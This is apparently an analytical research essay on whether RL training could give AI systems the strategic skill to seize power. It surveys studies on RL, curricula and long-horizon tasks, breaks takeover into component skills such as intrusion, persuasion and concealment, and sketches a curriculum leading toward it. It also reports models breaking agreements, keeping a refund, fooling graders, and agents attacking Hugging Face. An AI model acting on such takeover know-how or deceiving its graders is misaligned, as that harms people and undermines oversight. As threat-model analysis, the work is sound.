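Zhang, Neubig and Yue (not the Zhang and colleagues who trained the chess networks) tested this idea on small models, with 100 million weights, that they trained entirely on artificial arithmetic word problems. This gave them control over everything the models learned. With a commercial model, nobody knows exactly what was in its pretraining data, so it is hard to tell whether a skill that appears after RL is new. One of their problems might describe the animals in several zoos and ask for one of the totals. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it.

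Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then ran RL on one of four difficulty ranges and measured pass@128, counting a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL made the first attempt more reliable but never raised pass@128. This matches what Yue and colleagues found.

On harder problems, the result depended on which problems the model trained on. Problems with 11 to 14 operations were just beyond its pretraining, and it could solve some of them given many attempts. RL on these problems raised pass@128 on them and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations did not bring the same gains, because the model solved too few of them during training.

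Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL adds ability only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the practice tasks are at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. They recommend choosing tasks that the model fails on one attempt but solves within many, and updating the selection as it improves. This resembles the Generals.io curriculum.

A second experiment measured how much a model must know about a subject before RL. The researchers wrote problems with the same underlying arithmetic in two contexts, such as zoos and schools. In pretraining, the model saw problems with up to 20 operations in the first context. In the second, it saw only the simplest problems, with two operations, and the researchers varied how many it saw. RL then used problems of every difficulty in both contexts.

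RL failed to teach the model to solve problems in the second context when that context made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, but at 1%, RL worked even on problems with 20 operations. The model therefore needed a reasonable number of easy examples in the second context, but no hard ones. Its solutions to the harder problems also tended to have structures unlike those it had seen in the first context, which suggests that it was doing more than copying those structures with new nouns.

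The 1% figure comes from one small model and is not a general law. The threshold could lie anywhere between 0.1% and 1%. It is also unclear whether the share of the data or the absolute amount matters. One percent of this model's pretraining data was about 100 million tokens, whereas one percent of a commercial model's would be at least 50 billion. Accounts of coups surely fall far short of 50 billion tokens, but they could plausibly reach 100 million, and texts on politics, law and negotiation would add much more.

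### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove that in a simplified setting the starting probability determines how much RL costs. In their setting a model writes an answer of $N$ tokens, and each problem has one correct answer. The model is much simpler than a real one, because training changes only its last layer. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the base model gives the correct answer, $\varepsilon$ the error rate that the developer will accept, and $\gamma$ a measure of how easily the model can tell right tokens from wrong ones. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the number of answers that must be scored is about

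$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

If $\alpha$ is one in a hundred, $1/\alpha$ is only 100, and RL is practical. If the base model is no better than chance and has $v$ tokens to choose from at each step, $\alpha$ is $1/v^N$, so $1/\alpha$ grows exponentially with the length of the answer, a problem called the "base model barrier". Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that in the worst case no other algorithm that scores only complete answers can do much better.

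The barrier disappears if something can check the answer after each token. The model can then guess until it gets the first token right, move on to the second, and so on, which takes around $Nv$ guesses instead of $v^N$. In one of their experiments, $N$ was 128 and $v$ was 32, so the model would need about 4,000 guesses with a check after every token and about $5 \times 10^{192}$ without one.

In that experiment, for each of four of the 32 kinds of problem, the base model had a probability below $10^{-12}$ of giving the right answer. After about four million attempts, each scored only at the end, its average success on those four kinds was still around zero. It improved with a check after every token.

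The researchers also tested the base version of Qwen3-8B and the version its developer had trained further on problems from a standard mathematics test, with 64 attempts at each problem. The trained version did better on most problems, but both versions failed every attempt at the hardest ones. This fits the theory, though 64 attempts are too few to distinguish zero probability of success from a small one, such as one in a thousand.

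Strategy might be easier than the theory suggests, for two reasons. First, the barrier is a worst-case result, and in practice what a model learns on easy problems often helps with harder ones. Second, in the theory each problem has only one correct answer, whereas an election can be won in many ways. If a million different plans would succeed, a model may be far more likely to find one of them than to produce any particular plan.

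However, a strategy is much harder to check step by step than a proof. A mathematician can usually tell whether the first half of a proof is sound, but nobody can reliably do the same for a strategy. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume accurate checks and leave open how a system could learn to make them. The Generals.io critic learned to make similar checks, but from games that somebody won, so it could not have helped a system that had never seen a success.

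### Planning over many turns

These experiments on arithmetic and theory concern models that write a single answer. An agent instead takes an action, sees what happens and acts again. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of task with small models trained from scratch. The model receives some ingredients and has to combine them in the right order to make a particular item, such as a potion. Short tasks take up to 5 steps, middle tasks 6 to 8 and long tasks 9 or more. The model may take at most 20 actions.

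Their pretraining experiments show that a model can know each step and still fail at longer tasks. A model that had seen only short tasks solved 93% of short tasks within eight attempts, but only 0.8% of middle tasks and no long ones. When the researchers added middle tasks to its training at a ratio of 5%, it solved 52% of middle tasks. Adding long tasks at the same ratio raised success on long tasks from zero to 11%.

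This seems to conflict with the arithmetic experiment, where two-operation problems were enough in the second context. But that model had already seen long problems in the first context. Perhaps a model needs experience linking many steps together in some subject, and basic knowledge of the subject it is moving to. Long coding tasks could then provide the experience with many steps, and ordinary reading about politics could provide the basic knowledge. This is speculative, because the two arithmetic contexts had exactly the same logic under different words, while a coup and a repair job also differ in their logic.

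Men and colleagues then tested what RL could add. They pretrained three models on the same tasks but varied how well the examples were planned. In a good example, the text works out which ingredients are missing and how to make them before choosing an action. In a poor one, it just picks something from the inventory. The researchers trained each model further in two ways. One was RL with a reward only for making the item. The other was distillation, in which the student model makes its own attempts and a skilled teacher model shows, token by token, what it would have done instead. The figures are average success rates across short, middle and long tasks:

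| Planning in the pretraining examples | Before further training | RL on short tasks | RL on middle tasks | RL on long tasks | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All good | 79.3% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 77.6–78.2% |
| Half good, half poor | 26.1% | 36.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% | 41.3–42.7% |
| One-third good, two-thirds poor | 15.2% | 22.6% | 14.9% | 13.6% | 33.6–34.1% |

RL made no difference to the model trained only on good examples, because it had no bad habit to remove. RL helped the model trained on a mixture of good and poor examples, mainly by teaching it to plan the good way more often. The model trained on mostly poor examples improved only when it practiced short tasks. On longer tasks, it had almost no successes to learn from, and RL would have rewarded the bad moves in a rare success along with the good ones.

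Distillation from the teacher worked much better on this last model, more than doubling its success rate. It resembles the expert corrections that stop an imitator's mistakes from compounding, and it gives feedback on every token. But it requires a teacher that already has the skill, so a developer can use it to pass strategic skill from one model to another but not to create skill that no model or person has yet.

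Men and colleagues also question the use of pass@k on long tasks. Some of their base models scored almost nothing on long tasks before RL and much better afterwards. By the pass@k test this is a new ability, but the researchers disagree because the pretraining data already contained the good way of planning and the models just rarely used it for enough steps in a row. Byrnes made the same argument about the twenty-step task, and these experiments support it. They also suggest that a base model's failure in hundreds of attempts at a long task is poor evidence that RL can't teach it the task.

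These studies make the distinction between "new" and "sharpened" abilities look less important. RL builds on abilities the base model already has, but the trained model can succeed at tasks where the base model almost never would. The controlled studies used very small models, and the studies of larger ones used open models that are no longer near the best, so neither group shows how far RL can take the most advanced systems.

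### Whether takeover has an edge of competence

Step (A) is the claim that detailed accounts of successful takeovers are rare. This scarcity would help meet one of the arithmetic study's two conditions for RL to teach new skills, but work against the other. It helps by leaving models plenty of room to improve after pretraining. In this respect, the scarcity that is supposed to hold systems back makes takeover a better candidate for new skill than school mathematics, where models learn most of what they need during pretraining.

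But the record also shapes the habits a model brings to RL, and accounts of coups leave out most of the reasoning behind them. A model that learned to plan from such material might resemble the third model in the planning experiments, which learned nothing from practicing long tasks. Good planning habits from mathematics and programming might make up for this, if they carry over. A skilled teacher would also help, but nobody has one that can teach takeover.

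The condition about practice tasks is the hardest to meet. A full seizure of power is so far beyond the edge of competence that a model would always fail, and a clever failure would get the same score as a stupid one. Developers would therefore need a series of easier tasks that lead up to it. The first few could be, in order, negotiating a contract, winning a game of Diplomacy, and running a simulated company against competitors. Current models can probably succeed at some versions of each often enough to learn from them.

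Such a series would work only if each task taught something that the next one required. In the twenty-step example this was true by definition, because the long task consisted of the same steps as the short ones. In politics, some of the most important skills, such as keeping an ally's trust for two years or judging when to call in a favour, may appear only over long periods. A model could become excellent at one-hour negotiations without practising these skills, and short negotiations might even teach it to exploit people it will need later.

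The scores would also have to reward real skill at every level, and developers would need enough varied tasks near the limit of the model's ability as it improved. Which of these training environments exist, and whether skill from them carries over to gaining power, are separate questions. Companies that want a good negotiator or manager have their own reasons to build the lower levels of the series, so that part doesn't depend on anyone deciding to train a model for takeover.

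## How much long tasks can teach for the computation they cost

Part of premise (2) is that developers can afford enough practice on long tasks to make a model good at them. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to doubt this in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He compares how many bits of information a model can get from pretraining and from RL for the same amount of computation. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

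In pretraining, every token gives the model some information, because the model could have predicted it wrongly. A token carries at most about 16 bits, enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Ord estimates that it provides about 3 bits for most of training, because the model can already guess much of what comes next.

In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the model writes a whole attempt before it gets any information. If it passes with probability $p$, the result carries on average

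$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when the model passes half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it passes 1% of the time, because it nearly always fails and the failure is no surprise. Suppose an attempt takes 100,000 tokens. At a 50% pass rate, the model gets 0.00001 bits per token, 300,000 times less than from predicting text. At a 1% pass rate, it gets nearly four million times less.

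On a longer task, a model generates more tokens for each result and usually succeeds less often. For example, if a model gets each step right 95% of the time and one wrong step means failure, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and each result gives an average of 0.94 bits of information. It completes a 100-step task 0.6% of the time, and each result gives an average of 0.05 bits. The longer task takes five times as much computation per attempt and gives an eighteenth as much information, so the model gets about one-ninetieth as much for the same computation.

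Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 model wrote about a million tokens per attempt on software tasks that take a person an hour and a half. For month-long projects, he quotes Steve Newman: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." A developer could run a thousand copies at once and get up to a thousand bits a month, but would pay for a thousand months of work.

Ord qualifies his argument in several ways. The number of bits is an upper limit on what a model could learn, and the model may learn less from either method. A graded score can carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment matters for almost nothing. Still, he expects such a large gap to have practical effects. His best guess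 is that RL teaches narrow skills in great depth but adds little breadth, which would be more of a problem for premise (3) than for premise (2).

### How much of a model's ability comes from imitation

In July 2026, Byrnes used the same calculation in a broader argument that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation. He estimates that if half of a model's training computation went to RL, RL might supply only 0.01% of the information. In his hypothetical example, imitation raises the chance of completing a task from one in $10^{100}$ to one in a thousand, and RL raises it from there to 90%. Imitation then narrows the possibilities by about 322 bits, and RL by about 10.

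Without those last 10 bits, the model would fail almost every time. Byrnes accepts this, and writes that it would be absurd to deny that RL makes an important contribution to what models can do.

His evidence besides the information count includes the readability of the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. RL usually rewards only the final answer, not readable reasoning, so a model that RL had completely transformed might write gibberish. Chains of thought have become strange in places, but people can still mostly read them. This is decent evidence that RL has not completely changed how the models reason. It is weaker evidence about strategic skill, because a player can learn to choose much better moves and still describe them in ordinary words.

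Byrnes also notes that AI companies still spend money on demonstrations, which he thinks include worked reasoning by experts. By one published estimate, each company spends $10 billion to $15 billion a year on data, but that figure combines demonstrations with RL environments, and he couldn't find how much goes to each.

Finally, Byrnes cites three papers in which models without this kind of RL came close to models with it. One is the comparison by Yue and colleagues that began the debate over sharpening, in which the base models caught up when given many attempts. Another used a cleverer way of sampling from the base model, and the third made random changes to the weights and combined the answers of several altered copies by vote. He warns against relying on these papers too much, because they are out of date and tested open models instead of the best ones.

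He bases his working picture of RL on another paper. Its researchers looked inside models and concluded that RL mainly teaches them when to use reasoning moves they already have, such as going back a step or trying another approach. Learning this may not take many bits of information, but choosing well among familiar moves is a large part of strategy.

### Why a few bits may be enough

One reader of Byrnes's post replied that the most important things a model learns may be small. He said he could write a complete RL training program in about 500 lines, and that a model's goals and general reasoning might be similarly compact, whereas pretraining fills the model with specific facts, such as those about particular bakeries. A general habit of planning might also take few bits to specify. For example, a model that learned to check what could go wrong before an irreversible step would do better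 on many tasks.

A skill that takes few bits to describe can still take a huge number of attempts to find, as with the base model barrier. So this reply holds only if the model already plans well some of the time.

Developers' decision to put computation into RL is another reason to think it is worthwhile. If pretraining were a better use of that computation, a company could move computation from RL to pretraining until the two were equally worthwhile. But the published estimates of RL's share of training computation are only guesses. Byrnes first recalled hearing that it was more than half, then changed his figure to 20% after a reader reported a lower estimate. The reader got that estimate from an AI model, which based it on public models and hints about private ones.

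Even a reliable share would show only that additional RL is worth the computation. As another reader pointed out, pretraining has steeply diminishing returns, and ten times as much computation removes only about 11% of the remaining avoidable error. RL may look like a good use of computation partly because more pretraining now helps so little. Companies also choose tasks that improve their products, so their spending is weak evidence of the value of practising politics.

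In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed an explanation for why RL works despite providing so little information. He had at first agreed with Ord but was puzzled by how fast RL improves language models, sometimes with strong gains after only ten training steps. If each step uses 500 attempts, ten steps provide at most 5,000 bits, about as much as a model gets from 1,700 tokens of ordinary text, or two or three pages.

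Millidge thinks the difference lies in what information the bits carry, though he calls this account speculative. Pretraining teaches a model to predict every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a task succeeds. RL provides far fewer bits, but all of them concern success. He notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though fine-tuning gives feedback on every token.

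A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) illustrates how RL could filter out irrelevant tokens. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass, so the average is 0.25. Everything in a successful attempt gets a weight of +0.75, and everything in a failed one gets −0.25. (GRPO also rescales these numbers, but that doesn't change the result here.) A stock phrase that appears once in all 16 attempts gets a total of $4 \times 0.75 - 12 \times 0.25 = 0$. An action that appears once in each of the 4 successes and in only 4 of the failures gets $4 \times 0.75 - 4 \times 0.25 = 2$. Fine-tuning on the successes alone would reinforce the stock phrase as much as the useful action.

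Millidge's account also explains why RL needs a strong starting model. RL provides a few bits of information relevant to the task, which can improve a model slightly but can't teach it a language. The Generals.io agent, which started from random weights, needed about 260 billion timesteps of play. Developers of language models now often add a stage before RL called mid-training, in which the model imitates examples that resemble the RL tasks so that it succeeds often enough to learn from them. Step (A) matters again here because developers have few records of successful plots for mid-training and would have to rely on records of related activities, such as negotiation and management.

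The cancellation in GRPO becomes less reliable on long tasks, for two reasons given in *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Credit assignment gets harder with length, and the noise in an action's score can grow exponentially with the number of steps. GRPO also compares every action with the same average, even after the situation has changed. Suppose a research agent succeeds 90% of the time after a good first search and 10% after a bad one, for an average of 50%. After a good search, even a pointless action gets a score of +0.4 on average, because the attempt will probably succeed anyway. Jiang and colleagues measured this mismatch in a search task and found that it can get worse as attempts get longer. A critic like the one in the Generals.io agent corrects for it, but takes time to train.

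"Few but well-aimed" fairly describes RL on short tasks, but less so as tasks get longer, because each result still measures success but no longer shows clearly which actions caused it.

### Getting more from each attempt

The limit of one bit per attempt applies only when the model learns solely from whether it passed or failed. AlphaGo Zero learned to match a search's choices at every move, and a commenter on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website points out that this kind of training provides hundreds of bits per game. Developers of language-model agents use other methods to get more training signal from long attempts.

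*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind ProRL) combined several of these approaches to train an open model to reproduce machine-learning research. The model receives a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments, without access to the original code. A second model grades the result against a detailed list of requirements, so a partly successful attempt gets partial credit. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which made RL on the whole task impractical.

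The researchers first gave the model ordinary fine-tuning on general skills, then trained it by distillation on thousands of sessions in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet had worked on such papers. These sessions were too long for the model to take in at once, so the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces, each starting with the task and the reading of the paper. After this stage, the model took 733 turns per task on average, up from 115, and worked for 8.9 hours instead of 1.5.

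RL came last. The researchers stopped each attempt after two hours, graded whatever the model had produced, and compared the grades within each group. They later extended the limit to four hours and then six. The scores are averages over the 20 papers in a test called PaperBench:

| Stage of training | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on general skills | 38.6 | |
| Distillation from Claude's sessions | 55.9 | 17.3 |
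| RL with a two-hour limit | 57.3 | 1.4 |
| RL with a four-hour limit | 58.7 | 1.4 |
| RL with a six-hour limit | 62.6 | 3.9 |

Imitation produced about 70% of the total gain, which fits Byrnes's view. But RL on long attempts clearly helped too, and the stage with the longest limit, six hours, brought the biggest gain from RL, which is surprising if information per token matters most. This isn't a clean test, because the six-hour stage built on the training before it.

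Claude, the teacher, scored 69.8, so RL did not lift the student above its teacher overall. The student scored higher than Claude on 8 of the 20 papers, though differences on single papers may be noise. RL added little on other coding tests. The model fixed 314 of 500 software bugs after RL, compared with 304 before.

The grading also depended on work that people had already done. An AI agent wrote the lists of requirements used in training by studying each paper together with its official code. This method wouldn't work for a task that no one has completed.

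Training also lost time because most attempts hit the limit at the same moment. The machines that ran the attempts then stood idle while the grading model worked through the queue. Liu and colleagues reduced this idle time by starting the next attempts early.

Another technique applies RL to whole strategies as well as single actions. *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had a model write a short plan before it acted and then follow that plan throughout. For each task, the model tried four different plans eight times each. Training compared the plans with one another, and separately compared the eight attempts under each plan. In a simulated online shop, a small model trained this way completed 82.5% of tasks, compared with 62.2% for the same model trained with GRPO. Both methods learned from the final results of 32 attempts per task, so the gain came from making better use of those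 results, partly by having the model judge which of its steps had been wasted.

This method has drawbacks for the kind of strategy discussed here. The plan stays fixed, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a problem when circumstances change a lot, as they would with an opponent. They also score each plan by the best half of its attempts, so that clumsy execution doesn't count against a good plan. If attempts simply pass or fail, a plan that works four times out of eight gets the same score as one that always works. Ignoring that difference is harmless in a simulated shop, but it matters a great deal when a plot can be tried only once.

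Developers can also make the environment more helpful during training. Early in training, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026), in *Environments as Scaffold*, gave agents hints about what to do next, such as to enter the laboratory, and later gave them fuller descriptions of the situation. When tested without this help, the agents scored on average 2.8 percentage points higher than agents trained in the ordinary environment. But some got worse at noticing that a request lacked essential information, and one agent's score on that test fell from 41% to 34%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the hints made the agents too ready to act.

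An agent can learn more without hints by using hindsight. Jiang and colleagues compare what an agent did in successful attempts with what it usually does, and reward the actions typical of success. They also group actions by meaning, so that "Who is the US president?" and "I want to know who the US president is" count as evidence about the same action. They report that this makes training much steadier on long tasks. The method needs some successful attempts to learn from.

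These methods make the one-bit calculation too pessimistic for tasks like research and shopping. They help less with learning to seize power, because developers have no successful sessions to distil and nobody knows which hints would be right. Better comparisons between plans or actions would still help, but only in a simulation that the model can repeat many times and sometimes win.

### What measured progress shows

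If RL taught almost nothing on long tasks, progress on them might have slowed once developers came to rely on RL. The best-known measurements of this progress are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly software work, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This 50% time horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 3.5 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

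In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Part of this speedup comes from a new set of tasks, which steepened the trend by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. In March 2026, METR also corrected some recent values downward by up to 20%, or about one month of progress at the faster rate.

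METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks around that length, including some that the model fails. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends on a few very long ones and on the shape of the curve METR fits to the results. "At least 16 hours" could therefore mean 17 hours or much more.

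These measurements are evidence against any forecast that long tasks would soon stop progress, but they do not separate RL's contribution from pretraining's. Models also improved over these years through better data, more computation at inference, and better software around them. A model may also have acquired its skill at long tasks by distillation from another model, as KLong mostly did.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* connects the faster progress since 2024 with the growth of RL, and predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. The reasoning is that expanding RL added little to total training computation while RL was a small share of it. Using ten times as much RL raises the total by 9% if RL starts at 1% of it, but makes the total five and a half times as large if RL starts at half. Readers of the post added that the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds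 four times out of five, already seemed to have returned to its earlier growth rate. However, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, which is still much faster than the old pace.

A horizon measured in one kind of work may not apply to another. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected over 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude models on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks. In their example, a robot agent reliably makes a single movement but fails completely when it has to make three in a row, whereas web agents can handle three steps. As tasks got longer, errors in planning and memory became the main causes of failure. Wang and colleagues conclude that bigger base models won't be enough and agents need better methods for planning and memory.

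A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings beyond 16 hours. If the trend continued, models would be able to do tasks of that length in a little over two years at four months per doubling, or about four years at seven months. But models can practise METR's tasks in a sandbox, often much faster than a person could do them. A model that had to learn from real year-long campaigns for office would wait a year for each result, and cheaper computation would not shorten the wait.

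## Whether skill from training tasks carries over to gaining power

A model that can't practise year-long campaigns might still learn what it needs from tasks that are shorter and take fewer resources to run. Premise (3) is that skill learned on such tasks carries over to gaining power, and premise (4) is that enough carries over to matter when people resist.

### What has to carry over

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) imagines a company called Magma that trains a single model, Alex, to do anything a scientist could do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers. It then trains with RL on mathematics puzzles, games such as StarCraft and poker, software projects, factual questions and business advice. People judge many of the results, sometimes using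 an automatic measure such as a game score. By the end, Alex is what Cotra calls a generally competent creative planner, able to make unexpected plans for long-term goals in situations unlike any in its training.

Cotra expects this because the tasks are varied. A model that has to predict only one kind of text, such as New York Times wedding announcements, can do well by memorising. A model that has to predict many kinds of text very accurately has too much to memorise, so it does better by learning how causes lead to effects and how people think. She expects RL on many difficult tasks to push a model further towards this kind of learning. By contrast, she suggests that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which each practised a single game, mostly memorised sequences of moves.

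But Cotra assumes that the training works and says she won't defend the assumption, so her scenario is not evidence for premise (3). She also assumes that many copies of Alex could defeat all of humanity if they tried, which is a strong form of premise (4). For her scenario to come true, skill would have to carry over from computer work that people can score to a conflict with human institutions, which nobody has ever scored.

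*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) distinguishes competence from goals, either of which may fail to carry over to a new situation. It describes an experiment in which an agent's competence carried over but the goal its designers intended did not. The agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed a key for each box. In training, there were fewer keys than boxes. When researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it competently collected many keys it had no use for.

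Premise (3) requires only competence to carry over, and competence has several parts. Ngo and colleagues consider a system that plans by predicting the result of each action and estimating how good that result would be. Suppose such a system learns to plan by working on software projects and then has to win over a hostile parliamentary committee. Its planning habits, such as looking for weak points before it starts, might work as well as before, but its predictions about the committee's members would have to come from somewhere else, most likely human text. In the most plausible version of premise (3), therefore, RL supplies the planning skill and pretraining supplies the knowledge of people.

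Skill also has to generalise less if developers train systems on tasks that are closer to gaining power. Ngo and colleagues point out that developers may train systems directly on running organisations or outcompeting rivals. A system trained on both would have skills much closer to political strategy than one trained only to repair software.

### Six component skills

Gaining power would take several different skills, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. The main source on intrusion into computer systems is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published its latest results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). The main source on persuasion is a set of experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The best current evidence on running an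 organisation comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year.

| Skill | Is feedback fast and checkable? | Do developers train on it? | Best evidence from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into computer systems | Yes, a program can check the result within hours | They train on programming, which overlaps with it; not known for intrusion itself | GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest simulated network in 12 of 12 runs |
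| Persuasion | Fast for one conversation, slow for lasting change | Partly, since RL from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer | Hackenburg and colleagues found models more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers |
| Running an organisation | Fast in simulation, slow in reality | Not known | Claude Opus 5 ended a simulated year with $11,182 on average |
| Forming coalitions | Fast in games, slow with people | In research on Diplomacy; otherwise not known | Models agreed on prices with rivals, then broke the agreements |
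| Keeping a plan hidden | Fast for fooling a grader, slow for a long conspiracy | They try to prevent it, but can reward it by accident | Little, because nobody was defending AISI's simulated networks |
| Physical logistics | Fast in simulation, slow in reality | Not known | Ordering stock in a simulated business |

The intrusion results come from cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break through from start to finish. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, and in April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of that model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

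Zero Energy is harder because it has stronger security and its designers did not deliberately plant a route through it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, measured a similar jump on a different set of 226 challenges. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

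The Zero Energy result is limited evidence, because a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than the researchers intended, and the models' safeguards were off. But the network had no planted route, which matters for step (B) because no text could have described the way through it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI also saw both models do "original and experimental security research", behaviour it had not seen before. The individual techniques may still have been familiar.

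Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion by having people in the UK rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI model, and rate it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, AI models moved opinion by about 14 points and elite debaters by about 8. The researchers estimated how persuasive each of 275 human persuaders was, and none of the estimates exceeded the AI average. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

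This is impressive, but it is less clearly a strategic skill. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI model to human speed and message length, it did no better than coached debaters. Most of its advantage seems to have come from how much information it could deliver quickly. The conversations were also short, with a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were strangers to whoever was persuading them. A plotter needs a few people to stay loyal for months, and changing someone's opinion about a policy is weak evidence of an ability to keep that loyalty.

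In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, setting prices, ordering stock and negotiating with suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that some suppliers are adversarial, some deliveries fail, and the score is the money left at the end. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, finished with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. Opus 5's $11,182 comes from a later contest in which three models competed with one another, so it isn't directly comparable. Keeping the business going for a year is evidence of persistence, but the business is very small and has no staff to manage.

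The same contest provides the most recent evidence on coalitions. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models could email each other under pseudonyms, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. In the earlier tests, Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money. If simulated customers and rivals soon forget broken promises, a model that practises in such a simulation learns that breaking promises is profitable. That lesson would be a handicap in politics, where people remember who broke promises to them.

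Keeping a plan hidden is different, because training may give models unintended practice at concealment. Ngo and colleagues describe a system trained to grasp a ball with a mechanical claw. It learned instead to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the people training it scored this as a success. If developers penalise only the tricks they notice, training also favours tricks that are harder to notice. Still, fooling one grader for a moment is much easier than hiding a plan from many people for a year.

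Evidence on physical logistics is the thinnest. An agent ordering snacks for a simulated machine has to manage timing and stock levels, but it doesn't have to build, guard or transport anything. The robot agent, also tested in simulation, could make one movement but not three in a row, which suggests that skill at long office tasks doesn't automatically extend to physical ones.

### How far gains from training travel

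Forethought's view that RL generalises rather poorly would be a serious problem for premise (3) if it applied to planning. Some experiments suggest that planning can carry over. Ngo and colleagues cite work in which agents learned to plan without a built-in planner and could then solve problems harder than those they had trained on. Other agents learned representations that helped them navigate unfamiliar places. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French.

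In all of these cases, the new task had much the same structure as the old one. The harder puzzles were still puzzles, and an instruction in French needs the same kind of response as its English translation. The arithmetic experiments with zoos and schools had the same limitation.

Results from larger models are less encouraging. RL made KLong better at reproducing research papers but hardly better at fixing software bugs, although both tasks consist largely of programming. Training can also make a model worse at a related task. For example, agents that had received hints became less likely to notice that a request lacked essential information. In Diplomacy, a self-play agent did badly even with partners from a second run of the same training program.

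The difference may lie in how broad the training was. KLong was trained to reproduce papers, whereas Cotra's Alex is trained on almost everything a scientist does at a computer. Her argument implies that skills from narrow training will transfer poorly, so her view is unproven but not refuted. The emphasis on breadth also makes her view hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a model whose skills didn't transfer hadn't been trained on enough kinds of task.

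General-purpose models have beaten professional canvassers, which looks like a success for broad training, but they could have learned to argue from the enormous amount of argument in their pretraining text, with RL adding little.

### Telling RL and text apart

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and found that hundreds of the agents had coordinated with one another.

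The incident shows that current agents can cooperate on a large scale against a real target, but it doesn't show how they learned to. The agents had been trained on a lot of text about computer security and how teams of engineers divide up work, and they had also been through RL. Their behavior could be explained by the text, the RL, or both. The attack also began in a cybersecurity test, so it doesn't show that skill carried over from an unrelated subject.

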